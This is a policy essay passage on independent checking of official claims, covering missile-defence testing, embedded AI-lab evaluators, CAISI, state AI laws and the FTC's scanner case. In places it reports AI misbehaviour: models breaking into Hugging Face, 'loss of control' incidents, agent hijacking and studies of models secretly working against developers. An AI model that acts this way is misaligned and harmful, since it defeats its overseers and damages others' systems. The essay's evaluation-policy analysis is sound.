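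The record on long-range interceptors is less encouraging. Deliveries of kill vehicles stopped after a failed test in December 2010 and resumed after a single hit in June 2014. The failure itself seems to have caused the halt, which left the interceptors already in silos in place. By 2016 the testing office had judged that the system had not demonstrated an operationally useful capability, yet the agency was preparing to add 14 interceptors to the existing 30. Officials may have read the office's reports and still thought the North Korean threat justified more interceptors. But the programme was also exempt from the normal rules, so an unfavourable report did not delay it. The Union of Concerned Scientists wanted to end the exemption, have a team outside the agency design the test targets, and require the testing office to certify the test programme.

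In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to stop using contractors. He wrote in a memo that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, roughly the cost of one long-range interceptor test. CNN, citing unnamed sources, reported that the cuts were partly a response to the office's plans to oversee testing of the Golden Dome missile defense system.

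Some of the office's work probably duplicated the services' own testing, but the office exists to provide a second check. It oversees more than 200 programmes, and its staffing fell from one person for about every two programmes to one for every four or more. An office that small may still produce every report the law requires while sending fewer people to watch tests.

### Secret targets

The cut matters more for missile defence than for most weapons because outsiders can check so little. Until 2002, they knew roughly which objects the interceptors had to tell apart. In the first five tests, the target travelled with its spent rocket stage and a bright balloon about two metres wide. On 14 March 2002, the day before the sixth test, two Union of Concerned Scientists physicists issued a paper on the decoys in that test. In May, the agency announced that it would classify such details for all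 future tests.

The agency said the details could help an enemy. That is a good reason to hide details about realistic decoys but a weaker one for hiding details about obvious balloons. The interceptor had hit its target in the previous three tests, so the timing doesn't suggest that the agency was covering up a failure, but the agency had just received unwelcome outside analysis.

In 2011 the agency's director told Congress that every future test would include countermeasures. After the July 2013 test, his successor said only that the target had presented "a representative ICBM target scene". Outsiders had to infer that the test had probably included decoys, partly from a GAO official's remark that the target was complex. Only people with clearance could check whether the agency had kept its promise, and few of them would publish an opinion. Some of those few work in the testing office.

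### Assessors inside AI companies

AI developers choose their own assessors and negotiate what those assessors may publish. METR (2026) disclosed in June that its post about testing the model GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. In September, both OpenAI and Anthropic promised assessors more freedom to publish. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said they should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI committed to "editorial independence".

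Private negotiations changed more slowly. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cited two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have changed its position. Anthropic replied that the sources' description did not fit all its discussions, and that assessors it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

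On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of assessor, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish, so it is not yet fully independent in the sense used here. Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights after the review.

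METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows the value and limits of access. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public version of the August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which would have been very hard to reach from the public report alone.

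But this project began before the October arrangement, and its terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information. Anthropic redacted heavily, so outsiders can read METR's conclusion but have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR could say that redactions had occurred and which findings depended on them, though some were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If he is right, publishing the evidence would have increased the risk METR was measuring.

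### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access". The arrangements for outside assessors that OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower, and Transluce, one of the four assessors, says its access is not comparable.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can talk to |
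| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | One run only; the scope of a second study, of monitoring, is not settled |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models and records |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

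Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive the full findings, including those withheld from the public.

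Apollo's terms allow confidential information to be redacted, but a finding can't be redacted merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo verifies it independently. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that if OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so. Requiring confirmation or independent verification prevents Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but it also weakens the best source of unexpected findings, because a worried employee may have no document to prove the concern.

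*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's September principles also included time to fix findings before publication. This delay can protect users by keeping attackers from learning about a flaw before it is fixed, but it also leaves people relying on the old claim. Security researchers often handle this conflict by setting a fixed deadline, commonly 90 days, and then publishing whether or not the maker has a fix.

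Critics focused on what the assessors cannot see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that access should deepen. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but noted that none of the four studies examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information with outside collaborators, said the structure made it easy for the company to hide things. They may have a grievance, but they also have inside knowledge of the company.

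Lack of time can limit an assessment as much as secrecy can. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human's. The researchers disclosed this limitation themselves, and *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) later used it to argue that the study was incomplete. That article appeared in Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI.

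### Government testing and the White House accord

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements. In July 2025 it found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's researchers first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker, but when they combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. The public account comes from OpenAI itself, in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

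CAISI decides case by case whether to publish its results. It released a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, and its predecessor published joint reports with the British institute on American models in late 2024. But when CAISI's researchers examined Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, the public learned their view only from Anthropic's summary. Buyers need to know what the government found before they can treat its testing as evidence.

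Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which is also voluntary, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire theirs by the end of the month. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work without those standards.

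The table compares five of these arrangements.

| Assessor | Raw evidence | Freedom to publish | Power to delay | Money and appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon testing office | Wide, including secrets | Public reports omit secrets | Normally, before full production; not for the long-range interceptors | Pentagon budget; the president appoints the director with Senate approval |
| GAO | Legal right to agency records | Wide, apart from secrets | None | Congress funds it |
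| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of risk staff | Wide, with narrow redactions | None announced | Donations; Anthropic invites it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and records | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models | None announced | Unpaid; OpenAI approves its staff |
| CAISI | What companies agree to share | Its own choice, case by case | None of its own | Commerce Department |

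### Laws on disclosure and false statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these voluntary practices mandatory. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models before releasing them, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. If they redact a document, they must describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allows and keep the full text for five years. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

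The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an overclaim the developer honestly believed may still be illegal if it was careless. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the level at which the main duties begin, so the fine may matter less than the investigation.

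New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The state can sue over false statements or missing reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. A company whose framework commits it to little could easily pass an audit that only checks whether it followed that framework.

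Lawsuits can uncover evidence that companies would not volunteer, because a court can order both sides to produce documents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

### Evolv's weapon scanners

Consumer law covers some exaggerated claims about AI. Evolv Technologies sold scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals, advertising that they used AI to find weapons while ignoring harmless objects. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of overstating how well the scanners did both. According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student brought into a school in October 2022 and used to stab another student. The school then raised the scanners' sensitivity,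 which produced a 50% false-alarm rate. The scanners had also flagged laptops and ring binders.

Evolv settled with the FTC under an order that forbids it to make unsupported claims about detection, false alarms, speed or labour costs. It had to let some schools cancel their contracts but did not have to pay a fine. The company said the case was about its past marketing and that the FTC had not challenged the basic effectiveness of its technology. That is a fair reading of the order, so schools can't use the order to decide whether to keep their scanners.

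The FTC requires sellers to have a reasonable basis for a claim when they make it, which is very close to the test for an overclaim used here. The agency does not have to prove that anyone lied. But its order came two years after the stabbing, and the rule applies to companies selling things, so it does not cover a general's testimony or a president's interview.

### Warning signs

A reader without access to the evidence can still look for signs of an overclaim. Each also has an innocent explanation.

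| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals changed after a test | Managers of Brilliant Pebbles reduced a test's goals, then scored it at 90% | A fault made the first goal impossible, and the smaller test was still useful | The dated test plan and every later change |
| A moving denominator | The Emirates switched from missiles "detected" to missiles "engaged" | The new term is more accurate, or the old count revealed what radars could see | Both counts for the whole period |
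| Data withheld or withdrawn after a failure | The Pentagon's unpublished findings on Minab | Intelligence sources need protection, or the inquiry is unfinished | A publication date, or a briefing for people with clearance |
| A percentage without a count | The 97% claimed for missile interceptors | Somebody shortened a longer briefing | Successes, attempts and exclusions |
| A future system in the present tense | Edward Teller's letter calling the X-ray laser ready for engineering | Engineers often describe a design as if it existed | How many exist, and which have passed a test |

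The first sign can be hard to interpret, as one of Anthropic's promises shows. In 2023 the company committed to defining its fourth level of safety measures by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the fourth level still lacked the detailed warning tests the company had promised. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

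The revision was public and came seven months before the release, so Anthropic was not lowering a goal it had already missed. But the main version history on its website did not mention that the promise had been removed. Readers could find the removal only in a linked document showing the edits.

A warning sign makes an overclaim more likely but doesn't prove one. Suppose 30% of official claims are overclaims, and that 60% of overclaims and 30% of sound claims give a percentage without a count. Seeing a percentage without a count then raises the probability of an overclaim from 30% to 46%, because 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.21) = 0.46. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 63%. But signs are often related. Secrecy alone could explain both a missing count and missing data, in which case the second sign adds little evidence.

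### What checking costs

Independent checking takes time, and delay can be dangerous. The shield in the earlier example costs 30 against an expected loss of 50. If it is equally likely to stop 80% of attacks or only 40%, buying it at once gains 10 in the first case and loses 10 in the second, for an average of zero. A year of testing would reveal which is true, so the buyer could decline the shield if it stops only 40%.

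If the risk of attack is spread evenly over ten years, waiting a year gives up a tenth of the good shield's benefit of 40. The gain falls from 10 to 6, or 3 on average, so the test is worthwhile if it costs less than 3. If a quarter of the risk falls in the first year, the gain disappears. An official who wants to skip testing therefore has to show that the danger is close, not just serious.

Secrets can leak through assessors. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. During the autumn negotiations, the companies discussed having employees watch assessors at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures would reduce leaks, but staff may speak less frankly with a colleague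 listening, and an assessor confined to one company cannot compare its practices with a rival's.

Assessors may also come to depend on the companies they assess. Anthropic says its assessors should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. But it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its new evaluation business might not be. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

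METR takes no payment for its assessments, and donors pledged about $71 million to it in the six months to August. But it accepts access and free use of models from the companies, and it can do little of this work unless they invite it back. Its criticism of Anthropic's risk reports suggests that it has not been lenient with the company so far, but outsiders can't tell whether an assessor has withheld other criticism. Government funding would replace dependence on developers with dependence on the government, which the Pentagon's testers learned was a problem in May 2025. A levy on all developers, with a body outside the industry assigning the assessors, would reduce both kinds of dependence, though developers would still have to be compelled to give assessors access to their records.
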